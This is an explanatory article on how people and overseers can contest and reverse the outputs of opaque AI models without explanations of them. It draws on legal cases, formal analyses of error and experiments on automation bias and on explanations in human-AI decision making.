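# Contesting AI outputs without explaining them: how well overseers can flag and reverse the errors of opaque models

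## What does it mean to contest an AI output without an explanation?

To contest an AI output is to challenge it as wrong and ask someone to reverse it. Borrowers contest loan refusals, students contest accusations of cheating, and developers and auditors contest a model's answers when they test it. Many of these models are opaque. They learn their behaviour from data, and even their builders cannot fully explain how they produced a particular output. People can still contest such outputs, because showing that an answer is wrong is different from showing how the model reached it, although scholars dispute how far the first is possible without the second. An overseer is anyone or any system with a role in catching a model's errors: the person affected, a reviewer, an auditor, a developer, or another AI system acting for one of them.

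A dispute in Austria shows what such a challenge can involve. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union describes these facts in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on the judgment that followed. But her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case.

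A customer in her position who never learns anything about the agency's model can still ask which facts about her went into the assessment and compare them with her own records. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives examples of errors she might find: an out-of-date employment status, duplicate entries in a credit history, or a court record that belongs to someone else with the same name. She can then ask the agency to rerun the assessment with the corrected entry. She can also submit facts that the model never received.

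A reviewer at the phone company can also ask how close the score was to the cut-off, see how customers with nearly identical records fared, order a second assessment from another agency, or decide the application from scratch. None of this requires the model's code. Re-running the assessment takes only black-box access, which is the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access, to the model's weights and internal activations, is far rarer outside the company that owns the model.

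### Contestability and recourse

An AI system is contestable if someone can challenge an output as wrong and have it reversed when the challenge is sound. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sorts the ways a system can fall short of this into five. The person may get no reason for the decision, or a reason but no means of checking it. She may have good evidence but nowhere to submit it. An appeal body may exist but apply no clear standards. Or her challenge may succeed but change nothing, as when a credit bureau admits an error but doesn't correct the record.

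*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses a less demanding definition of contestability, which is providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The paper distinguishes evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and its definition requires only enough to trigger a review.

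Recourse is a neighbouring idea that starts from the opposite assumption. The computer scientists who brought the term into machine learning meant a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs within her control, as Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, report. They illustrate it with a university that admits a student if

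0.5 × (SAT score / 1500) + 0.5 × (grade average / 3) ≥ 1.

A university rejects a student whose SAT score of 1200 and grade average of 3.0 give her a total of 0.9, short of the 1 she needs. Recourse advice would be to raise her SAT score to 1500 or her grade average to 3.6, since either change would bring the total to 1. If she had actually scored 1500 and a clerk had typed 1200, changing the recorded score to 1500 would also reverse the decision, but she would need to contest the decision rather than improve her score.

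Venkatasubramanian and Alfano themselves use "recourse" for any systematic way of reversing unfavourable decisions, which would include much of contestability. The narrower sense is more useful for distinguishing the two ideas, and Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) note in *Conceptualising Contestability* that recourse in this sense presupposes a correct decision. Recourse and contestation also require different information. Huang and Grote observe that advice on recourse has to concern things a person can change, such as getting another year of work experience. But the facts that help someone contest a decision often concern things she cannot change. For example, it may help her to know that she would have got the interview if she had been white.

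A decision can be wrong in two senses. Let *y* = 1 if a loan applicant would repay and *y* = 0 if she would not. The bank cannot observe *y*, so it estimates the probability of repayment from her recorded features *x* and lends if that probability exceeds some threshold τ. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively correct if it matches *y*, and epistemically correct if it matches what the true probability, given her true features, would warrant. Suppose a bank with a threshold of 90% refuses 100 people who each have an 85% chance of repaying. All 100 refusals are epistemically correct, but about 85 are normatively incorrect because those applicants would have repaid.

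A loan applicant who proves that a false entry in her file changed the result is contesting the decision on epistemic grounds. If the file is accurate but leaves out something important, she can supply the missing fact and argue that the bank has misjudged whether she would repay. The correct answer, or ground truth, often can't be known. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

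### Three things that people call an explanation

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy loan model that helps clarify what it means to contest an output. The model counts applicants as continuously employed if they have a job and have taken no career breaks. It gives the loan to continuously employed applicants and refuses everyone else. It would therefore refuse a woman who has a job but whose file shows a career break.

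A mechanistic explanation describes the internal computation that produced the output. In the loan example, the explanation would be that the model combined two inputs into an intermediate value for continuous employment, and that it output a refusal because this value was false. Explaining a large neural network's output this way requires tracing the computation through its weights and activations, which takes white-box access and a good deal of research.

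A post hoc explanation is an after-the-fact summary of which inputs the output appears to depend on. It might show only that the woman's career break counted against her. LIME, a widely used method, produces such summaries by feeding the model many slightly altered versions of a case and fitting a simple linear formula to the results. The size and sign of each term indicate how much an input seems to matter near that case, and in which direction. Another common form is the counterfactual explanation, which here would be that she would have got the loan without the break. Both need only black-box access, and neither would reveal the intermediate step about continuous employment.

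Evidence that the output is wrong differs from an explanation because it need not include any information about the model. It might be a payroll record showing that she never took a break, or a letter from her employer saying that the break was for training it had asked her to do.

Leofante and colleagues accept that an applicant can object to a refusal whatever the reason for it, though they think an explanation helps her do so. They think that objecting to the model's reasoning, or to the model as a whole, does require an explanation. So the claim that people can contest without explanations is most plausible for single outputs.

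Confusing these categories does practical harm. An organisation can meet a duty to explain by telling someone that her risk score was 0.73, but, as Stewart points out, she still cannot verify the score or test an alternative. Conversely, as Huang and Grote remark, a figure for the model's uncertainty about her case explains hardly anything, yet it could help her get the decision reopened. The Court of Justice mixed the categories in its Austrian judgment. It held that handing over an algorithm is not an adequate explanation, and suggested that it might be appropriate to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to something she could test.

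### Four ways to challenge an opaque model

An anomaly signal is a measurement suggesting that an output is unusual or uncertain and deserves review, without identifying the reason. Examples include a score just below the cut-off and an applicant unlike anyone in the training data. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) describes a proposal to pass decisions through a second automated system, run by someone outside the organisation, and to send cases to a human when the two systems disagree.

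A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to related questions obey a rule that the correct answers must obey. If two loan applicants differ only in income, one might expect the higher earner to be at least as likely to repay. If that rule holds, a model that estimates otherwise is wrong about at least one of them, but the check alone doesn't show which. However, Freiesleben and colleagues point out that exceptionally high incomes sometimes go with irregular cash flow, so a model that breaks the rule may be right.

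A counterfactual probe changes part of one case to see whether the decision changes. It resembles a counterfactual explanation, except that the overseer chooses what to change. This matters when the two sides have opposed interests, because an organisation that picks which counterfactuals to disclose can pick the harmless ones. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people submit a limited number of their own counterfactuals.

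An appeal is a request for a new decision from someone with the power to reverse the disputed output. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes what people want from an appeal as "a credible second look". Alfrink and colleagues warn that a human reviewer offers little protection if they have no authority to change the decision or see only what the model supplied.

These methods support four steps, in order: notice, flag, judge, reverse. In the phone case, the customer notices that the refusal does not fit her record, and her complaint flags it for review. Someone who has the correct facts judges whether the assessment was wrong, and the operator reverses the refusal by offering her the contract. Anomaly signals and consistency checks mostly help with noticing and flagging, while appeals provide a way to judge and reverse. Probes can also help with the later steps. If a customer proves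 that an entry was false, and the model approves her once someone corrects it, the company can hardly defend the refusal without casting doubt on its own model.

### Where the idea came from

European law restricted fully automated decisions as early as 1995, but contestability as a goal for designers is more recent. Hirsch, Merced and colleagues (2017), in *Designing contestability*, arrived at this goal while building an automated tool to assess and train psychotherapists. The tool rated the therapists who used it, and a bad rating could hurt their careers. According to a summary by Lyons and colleagues, the strategies proposed in the paper already included explanations and confidence scores, along with testing the model for accuracy, training its users and monitoring it over time.

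In *Shaping Our Tools*, Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli argued that contestability had advantages over transparency and explainability as a policy goal. They had professionals in mind, especially clinicians who use software to support medical decisions.

Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) broke more sharply with explanation in *Contestable Black Boxes*. They argued that an explanation may describe how a system reached a decision without revealing whether the decision broke any rules. They proposed that every contestable system have a formal specification of the rules it must follow, and that a complaint trigger a check of the disputed decision against those rules.

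Aler Tubella and colleagues used the example of Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition authority investigated complaints and cleared the airline. For such a case, the researchers suggested rules, for example that the airline must sell out its cheaper fare tiers before opening more expensive ones, and that prices in a tier must stay within 30% of their average on the same route and day over the previous five years. An investigator can check both rules from sales records without examining how the algorithm works. The approach requires thorough records, including the version of the software in use at the time. The researchers expected it to work best where the rules are clear and depend little on the outside world. This excludes many disputes, such as whether a particular borrower will repay, which no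 rule written in advance can settle.

In 2019, the Australian government made contestability a separate principle in its draft AI ethics framework. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 public submissions on the draft. They found agreement that contestability should protect individuals, but little agreement on what it was. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguished tools that let expert users challenge a system from procedures for people affected by its decisions.

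Alfrink and colleagues reviewed the literature and combined its proposals into a framework with five features of a contestable system, including human review and tools for outside scrutiny, and six practices for developing one. The framework applies contestability to a system's whole life, so that people can dispute the choice of data or the purpose of a model before it makes any decisions. Four years later, Huang and Grote narrowed the idea back to individual decisions, arguing that justifying a model for a whole population requires different information than challenging one of its outputs.

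### Measuring whether a method works

Three numbers measure how well a method picks out wrong outputs. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and a method flags 180 of the wrong ones along with 490 correct ones. Its detection rate is 90%, its false alarm rate is 5%, and its precision is about 27%.

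| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct outputs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is 180/200, or 90%, and the false alarm rate is 490/9,800, or 5%. But precision is 180/670, so only about 27% of the flags are right, and a reviewer who reversed every flagged output would fix 180 errors and introduce 490 new ones. Flagging and judging therefore have to be separate steps. The flags are still useful because the reviewer reads 670 cases instead of 10,000, and wrong outputs are about 13 times as common among the flagged cases as in the whole set.

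Precision depends heavily on how common errors are to begin with. If *r* is the share of all outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

If a method still flags 90% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones, its precision rises to about 67% when 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong and falls to about 3.5% when only 20 are. A method that does well on a test set with many errors can therefore give reviewers mostly false alarms on a model that seldom errs.

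The detection rate is also the hardest of the three to measure. Reviewers can calculate precision by examining the 670 flagged outputs, but to find the 20 errors the method missed, they have to search the 9,330 unflagged outputs.

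## Does proving an output wrong require an explanation of it?

Proving an output wrong often does not require an explanation of it. A person who can show that a decision rested on false or incomplete facts has a case against it, whether or not anyone can explain the model. She needs to know something about the model's reasons when both sides agree on the facts and she disputes the conclusion drawn from them, or when the reason itself would be unlawful. Scholars disagree about how much explanation is still needed, partly because they apply different standards of proof.

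### The case for explanation

"Contestability requires an explanation," Lyons and colleagues write. According to the submissions they analysed, a person has to learn that someone has made a decision about her, then find out enough about it to judge whether to dispute it, and then find grounds for the dispute. An explanation is supposed to supply both the information and the grounds. These are opinions about what a good process should contain, so they can't show that challenges fail without explanations. Lyons and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual explanation would probably not be enough to win a case in court, and that a decision-maker could shape an explanation to discourage a challenge.

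Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, treat explainability and contestability as co-dependent: "Without explainability, contestation becomes arbitrary." Both main conditions of their formal definition of contestability presuppose a function that turns the system's decisions into something a human can interpret, so a system without explanations cannot meet it. Yet they concede much of their opponents' case by accepting that outcomes and audits of error patterns can support "partial contestability" when full explanations are unavailable.

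Selbst and Barocas (2018) make a more detailed argument in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. They call explanations necessary but not sufficient, and argue that people use intuition to get from a description of a model to a verdict on it. In one of their examples, researchers inspected a model that predicted complications from pneumonia and found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see that something has gone wrong. The pattern in the hospital's records was real, but it arose because asthmatic patients monitored their breathing, came to hospital earlier and received faster and more focused treatment.

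This example favours explanation because an ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed the problem. Test cases drawn from the same records would contain the same pattern, so the model would score well on them.

But Selbst and Barocas, who are a source for this approach, also criticise it. Suppose the pneumonia model had relied on a history of skin cancer instead. A doctor would find that odd but couldn't say whether it was an artefact or a discovery, and machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that nobody expected. People can also find a false story intuitive. In another well-known case, an explanation showed that a model for telling wolves from huskies relied mostly on snow in the background. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and concluded that the story would have been just as convincing the other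 way round. They recommend that developers document how they built a model, because a description of the finished model can't show why its rules are reasonable.

They also noticed that the 2017 proposal that made counterfactual explanations popular gives only one example of a successful challenge, which involves inaccurate or missing data. In such a case, the applicant wins by correcting the record, without disputing the model's inferences.

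### Four levels of error

Freiesleben and colleagues tried to settle this question formally, starting from their two senses of a correct decision. A normatively correct decision matches whether the applicant would repay, and an epistemically correct one matches what her odds of repaying warrant. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with her true features *x* repays, and τ the bank's threshold for lending. The bank doesn't know *p*. It has only a model's estimate *q* and a record *x̃* that may contain mistakes, so it lends if *q*(*x̃*) > τ.

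Errors can therefore enter in three places. The estimate *q* may differ from *p*, the record *x̃* may differ from the true features *x*, and *x* may leave out something that affects whether she will repay. The paper then ranks four claims that a person might establish, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What the person has shown | Evidence the paper assigns to it |
|---|---|---|
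| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges whether she would repay | Overlooked facts that overrule the decision |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what her true features warrant | Wrong input data; equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for some case close to hers | Counterfactual explanations; Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for some case close to hers | LIME |

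If her record is accurate, an epistemic error in her own case is also an error near her, because the cases near her include her own. A wrong decision near her implies a wrong probability near her. Neither inference holds in reverse. The top two levels have no such logical link, because a bank can be right, given the odds, to refuse someone who would have repaid.

All four levels hold the bank to its own standards. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical complaints, such as that a 90% threshold is too strict or that the bank's data reflect past discrimination.

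### Why explanations show only an error nearby

An explanation of a model describes its behaviour. To find an error in that behaviour, a person also needs some idea of how a correct model would behave. Freiesleben and colleagues consider three rules of thumb that could supply that idea, and assume for the sake of argument that each is true.

One rule is that very similar people should get the same decision. A counterfactual explanation can reveal a conflict with this rule by showing that a tiny change would have flipped the result. The paper uses a toy example to show why this isn't enough. Each applicant has a single feature *x* between 0 and 1, and her true chance of repaying equals *x*. The bank wants to lend when the chance is above 50%. Its model estimates the chance as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* otherwise, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75 when it should approve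 everyone above 0.5.

An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 40% and is refused a loan, while an almost identical applicant at 0.26 gets an estimate of 52% and is approved. (The paper uses 0.25 for the second applicant, but there the estimate only equals the threshold.) The refused applicant objects that two such similar people deserve the same decision, and she is right. But their true chances are 20% and 26%, so the bank should have refused them both, and the model's mistake was approving the second applicant.

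The model also refuses another applicant, at 0.8, with an estimate of 40%, while it approves a neighbour at 0.74 with an estimate of 52%. Her complaint is the same as the first applicant's, but this refusal is wrong, because her true chance is 80%. Overseers can't distinguish the two cases from the counterfactual alone.

LIME's linear formula can conflict with a rule about direction, such as that a higher income should never count against an applicant. For an applicant at 0.6 in the toy example, LIME would correctly report that raising *x* lowers the model's estimate of her chance of repaying, although it actually raises that chance. The model's probabilities near her are therefore wrong. At 0.55, for example, it estimates 90% when the true chance is 55%. Yet it correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of her. Even inferring that a probability is wrong requires LIME's formula to fit the model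 closely enough.

Anchors are sets of conditions that, when they hold, almost always produce the same decision in cases near the one explained. They can conflict with a belief that certain facts are reason enough for the opposite decision. If an Anchor shows that a bank refuses nearly everyone who wants more than 31 months to repay, and good savings really are reason enough to lend for that long, then the bank wrongly refuses people who have good savings and want that long to repay. This doesn't help an applicant without good savings. An applicant who has them doesn't need the Anchor, because the belief about savings and the refusal itself are enough to show that the bank was wrong to refuse her.

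Freiesleben and colleagues also trained decision trees on 1,000 German loan records. One tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have approved her if she had asked for 1,382. Few banks would defend that result, but the tree was deliberately overfitted. It classified 68% of test cases correctly, and approving everybody would have scored 70%. It also refused 26.4% of the good borrowers. On a test set of 200 people, those rates imply about 70 refusals, of which about 37 went to good borrowers. A refused applicant could therefore argue from the tree's error rates alone that her refusal was more likely wrong than right, which she could not have learned from being told that a larger request would have been approved.

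The theorems prove that a conflict between an explanation and a sound intuition doesn't guarantee an error in that particular case. Such a conflict might still make an error more likely. Freiesleben and colleagues call it a very weak signal because most models err somewhere, but they did not measure how weak. One test would be to check whether refusals with strange counterfactuals are wrong more often than other refusals. The theorems also cover only explanations based on a model's inputs and outputs. The researchers expect their conclusion to hold for mechanistic explanations too, but they did not analyse them.

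### Equally good models that disagree

Developers make many choices that their data don't settle, including the random seed used in training. Different choices produce models that perform about equally well overall but decide some individual cases differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that there are grounds to contest a bank's decision if such models disagree about the case and the bank has no good reason to prefer the one it uses.

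Let *a* be the share of these models that would approve an applicant. If the correct decision is to refuse her, a model picked at random errs with probability *a*. If the correct decision is to approve her, it errs with probability 1 − *a*. So, whichever decision is correct,

probability of error ≥ min(*a*, 1 − *a*).

Suppose the bank refused her and 30 of 100 such models would have approved her. The estimated bound is the smaller of 30% and 70%, which is 30%. With only 100 models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 39%.

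The 30% figure is the minimum chance of error for a model picked at random before anyone knows what it will decide, so it doesn't mean that her refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusal is correct, only the 30 models that would have approved her are wrong, and if approval is correct, all 70 refusing models are wrong, including the bank's. The split alone isn't enough to tell which is true. This minimum can also never exceed 50%, so it can't show that an error is more likely than not.

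Disagreement therefore proves an error somewhere among the models, much as a strange counterfactual proves one somewhere among neighbouring cases, so it is weaker evidence than its place in the table suggests. It does show that the applicant's result depended on an arbitrary choice, since she might have got the loan with another random seed. That is a good reason to review her case, but not enough to reverse the decision.

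The argument depends on several assumptions:

- **The bank's choice of model was arbitrary.** A bank that chose its model because it was fairer or slightly more accurate can reply that the bound describes a random pick and not its own model.
- **The record is accurate.** If it isn't, all 100 models are judging someone who doesn't exist.
- **Nobody built the set of models with her in mind.** Otherwise either side could keep training models until it had the split it wanted.

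Agreement doesn't prove that a decision is right, either. If 100 models learned from the pneumonia records, they might all rate an asthmatic patient as low-risk. The bound would then be zero even though every model was wrong.

Why the models disagree also matters. If the threshold is 90% and their estimates of an applicant's chance of repaying range from 89% to 91%, she is a borderline applicant and more modelling won't help much. If the estimates range from 40% to 99%, that suggests the data contain little about people like her, so the bank has more reason to gather further facts before it decides.

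In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) raises a related objection to a different framework, in which people propose alternative decision rules. He argues that pointing to another system that gives the wanted result doesn't justify switching to it unless one can say why the other system is better. Sampling the models at random partly answers him, because 30 models out of 100 are harder to dismiss than one the applicant picked herself, but she still can't say why the 30 are right.

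### Wrong data and overlooked facts

Correcting the record is a much stronger challenge, because if the bank's model then approves the application, the bank can't defend its refusal without questioning the model.

The argument holds the bank to its model, though, without proving that the model is right. In the toy example, suppose the record puts an applicant at 0.2 when she is really at 0.3. Correcting it raises her estimate from 40% to 60% and gets her the loan, although her true chance of repaying is only 30%. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the one from disagreeing models, which requires that the record be right and allows that the model may be wrong. An applicant can make both arguments in the alternative, as lawyers often do, but she can't treat both sets of assumptions as true at once.

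Overlooked facts, by contrast, can overturn a decision that was reasonable given the information the model had. If software flags a student's essay as cheating, she can produce handwritten notes, early drafts or the file's version history. These show that the essay alone was not enough evidence to judge whether she cheated, even if the software analyzed it correctly.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that if a decision-maker always has the best possible model for the evidence it has, adding evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. This is true when the decision threshold is 50%, but it can fail at other thresholds. Suppose a bank lends only to people with at least a 90% chance of repaying, and 100 applicants each have a 94% chance. The bank would lend to all of them, and about 6 would default. Now suppose new evidence shows that 50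 of the applicants are certain to repay and the other 50 each have an 88% chance. The bank would refuse the second group, about 44 of whom would have repaid, so its expected number of wrong decisions would rise from 6 to 44.

The bank is still better off by its own standards. Its 90% threshold means that it treats a bad loan as nine times as costly as a missed good one, and with that weighting its expected cost falls from 54 units to 44. The principle of using all available evidence still holds if errors are weighted by their cost, but it holds on average over everyone. An applicant will usually submit extra facts only when they help her, and the bank has to allow for that.

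There is also seldom a model for estimating how much a new fact should matter, so the applicant has to negotiate with a person and persuade them that it changes her odds. Such evidence also can't correct every mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine an applicant whose circumstances all count against her, but who would repay the loan because she would win the lottery.

### Unlawful reasons

Huang and Grote agree that people need information rather than explanations as such, and that counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find data errors. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual might reveal the mistake if it happened to mention that ratio and gave a cut-off she knows she meets. Showing her the record would reveal it directly.

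Huang and Grote disagree with Freiesleben and colleagues about discrimination. If an applicant would have got an interview had she been white, with everything else unchanged, Huang and Grote think this alone can be enough to demand that the employer revoke its decision. The two papers are less opposed than they look, because Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask for enough to justify reversal. They also define error differently. Huang and Grote count a forbidden reason as an error in itself, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues measure error against the odds of repayment, which a lender's decision could match perfectly while still depending unlawfully on race.

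The counterfactual is usually only part of the case. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a lawsuit over hiring software that used personality tests. To show that he lost a job because of the test, he would need to know that a better score would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his condition caused the low score and had little bearing on the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point, which another applicant with the same score might not have.

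In a medical example, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his diet. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the prediction is generally reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that in his case means he has too much iron. His diagnosis is what Freiesleben and colleagues would call overruling evidence. The counterfactual helps by showing him which fact about his health is worth mentioning.

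The useful counterfactual is hard to find. A model might reject a non-white woman, and still reject her if either her gender or her race were changed, but accept her if she were a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing combinations of characteristics. Five characteristics with two values each give 31 combinations to test, and each further characteristic roughly doubles the number. Huang and Grote assume that the organisation may want to hide its errors, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that it wants to get decisions right. People who query the model themselves may not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote would give them a case worker who knows the law and the field.

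### What explanation still gives

Some philosophers argue that high-stakes systems do not need explanations if they are reliable enough. Buijsman attributes this view to London, Krishnan, and Durán and Jongsma. London points out that doctors have long used treatments that worked for reasons nobody understood. This is a good argument for using a reliable model, but it is less help to someone disputing a single output. If the model is 95% accurate, she has to show that her case is among the 5% it gets wrong.

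Buijsman's best argument for explanation concerns disputes where both sides accept the facts. A student may agree that she missed four classes and handed in an essay late, and still think these are bad reasons to fail her. Access to her data won't help, because the data are correct. She can submit new facts or ask for a fresh decision, but she can't rebut the reasoning behind the decision unless someone tells her what it was.

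It is unclear how often disputes are of this kind. Stewart analysed litigated cases and found that access to evidence was the main obstacle in 74% of them and opacity in only 7%. This suggests that the lack of an explanation is seldom the main problem. But people who never learn why a model rejected them are unlikely to sue, so court records probably undercount the cases in which opacity was the obstacle.

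Krishnan argues that auditors can detect bias without explanations by comparing a model's outcomes across groups. Such comparisons can reveal that a model treats a group worse, but they don't settle individual cases. Huang and Grote note that a model can perform similarly across groups and still reject one applicant because of her race, or harm a group without harming every member of it. The individual needs to know what her own result depended on, and she can learn that from a counterfactual without anyone tracing the model's internal computation.

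Explanation might also help developers repair the cause of an error, since reversing one refusal doesn't stop the model from making the same mistake again. The outputs alone are sometimes enough for this too. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the moon's shape and colour made the likely cause obvious. Buijsman expects subtler errors to require more, and points to mechanistic research that isolates the parts of a network behind a behaviour. He admits that the hope of targeted repairs may be "wishful thinking", because changing those parts can have unintended effects. Experiments can answer the separate question of whether explanations help people notice errors in the first place.

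His own proposal is to ensure that someone can explain the final decision, even if nobody can explain the model. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score well and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. Any customer whose claim is rejected can then ask a person for the reasons and dispute them, without needing to know the model's reasons.

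## Do explanations help people catch wrong outputs?

In most experiments, explanations have not helped people catch wrong outputs. They make people more willing to accept an AI's advice, which helps when the advice is right and often hurts when it is wrong. The exceptions are mostly explanations that let a person check the answer. In at least one large experiment, links to sources worked better than explanations, even though they don't show how the AI reached its answer.

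A typical experiment shows people a series of cases with an AI's advice on each, some of it wrong, and lets them make the final decisions. Rejecting wrong advice counts as detecting an error, and rejecting right advice counts as a false alarm. If an explanation only makes people more trusting or more suspicious, both rates fall or rise together. People are getting better at telling right advice from wrong if the gap between the rates widens. Overall accuracy can hide whether this has happened, because people who work with a mostly reliable AI can score better just by agreeing with it more.

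### Early experiments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that in many experiments that seemed to show explanations improve decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one of them, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help. The AI alone scored 87%, so participants could have done better by accepting all its answers.

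Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only its recommendation and a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for an answer to the logic question.

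With the confidence score alone, people judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people without help and 84% for the AI alone. With an added explanation of the recommended answer, the figure was 88%. No explanation significantly improved on the confidence score in any task, even when a researcher had picked the highlights by hand. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, it raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. People could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes there, so they may have learned to distrust it.

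*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. Because the analysis covered overall performance, it can't show whether explanations had no effect or had opposite effects on right and wrong advice.

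The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered far more than explanations. Together they outperformed either one alone when the person was better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, an AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People who scored 81% alone at classifying photographs of birds reached 90% with its help, but people who scored 55% alone at spotting fake hotel reviews reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

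### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. Most of the experiments here measure errors of commission.

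*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. To measure automation bias, the trial planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. Both groups had sound advice on the remaining three cases, so the gap on the cases with planted errors was probably about twice the overall gap of 11.6 points.

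Researchers can also compare how well the same people do with right and wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The team made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

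Both experiments compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so the gaps reflect both the loss of useful help and the influence of the wrong advice. A stricter method is to record each person's answer before they see the advice, then count how often they abandon a right answer to follow wrong advice.

Explanations don't reliably counter this bias, though they are meant to. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

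### Experiments with language models

Four recent experiments allow a comparison of what people did with right and wrong advice from language models:

- **Used cars.** Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Advice from GPT-5.1 was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants saw written explanations, and some saw separate verdicts that the model had reached from the photographs and from the specifications.
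- **Factual questions.** *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered eight obscure factual questions with an AI that was right half the time. Its answers came with or without explanations, and with or without links to sources.
- **Exam problems.** Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people eight science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants saw the answer alone or with one of four additions: the model's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.
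- **Fact-checking.** Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people whether to use an AI's verdicts on eight claims or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two documents of evidence. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

The table shows how often people rejected the advice with and without each aid. The figures for the exam problems are calculated from the accuracy and recall that Palod and colleagues report.

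| Experiment | Aid | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars | Explanation | 40% → 38% | 30% → 25% |
| Used cars | Separate verdicts | 42% → 36% | 30% → 25% |
| Factual questions | Explanation | 22% → 17% | 33% → 22% |
| Factual questions | Links to sources | 22% → 32% | 33% → 27% |
| Exam problems | Raw reasoning | 47% → 45% | 39% → 24% |
| Exam problems | Summary of reasoning | 47% → 48% | 39% → 35% |
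| Exam problems | Argument for the answer | 47% → 42% | 39% → 25% |
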